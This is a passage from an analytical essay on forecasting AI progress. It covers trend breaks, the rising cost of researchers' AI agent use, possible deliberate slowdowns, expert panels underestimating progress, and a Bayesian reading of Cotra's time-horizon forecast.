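The model also assumes that breaks are independent, which is doubtful here because a sudden gain in capability can cause an incident that leads to a pause. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. Some of that increase came from existing researchers changing fields, which could slow other research without any formal pause.

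Costs could also slow progress. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. If it kept growing at that monthly rate, it would exceed $650,000 a day by the following October. Spending growth has to slow well before then, and research gains that depend on it may slow too.

Governments or companies might also agree to a lasting slowdown, which would be a downward slope change. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out proposals for AI legislation in a second essay on pacing development. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their dates for a superhuman researcher. If they gave a 60% chance of one by some date on that assumption, and there was a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevented it, the overall chance would be 45%.

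### What a missed forecast shows

Expert panels have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

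Too long a data window could cause a miss in this direction, but so could other mistakes. In the worked example, if a forecaster knows the true trend of 14 points but leaves out jumps, the outcome will exceed the top of their 90% interval 39% of the time, and changing the window would not fix that. Panel members may also combine several trends with personal judgement, so readers can't tell from the median answer what data they used.

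Cotra's forecast started from the 2019–2025 trend. Her median horizon was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is therefore near her 80th percentile. She gave an outcome that high about a one in five chance, so it isn't strong evidence against her forecast, even though her median was too low.

Her range was still probably too narrow. If her uncertainty was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, she gave only about a 1% chance of 90 hours or more, and 90 hours was the result of extending the trend since 2024. A forecaster who can't tell which of two windows is right can mix the two forecasts. For example, giving the fast trend a weight of one quarter would have raised the chance of 90 hours or more above 10%.

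A very surprising result may not be enough to reject a forecasting method. Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of nine to one in favour of a model that gave some outcome a 4% chance, over a rival that gave it 40%. After the outcome occurs, the odds are 0.36 to 0.40, or close to even. If many panel members are wrong on the same question, their misses also don't count as many separate tests, because one unexpected jump can make all of them wrong.
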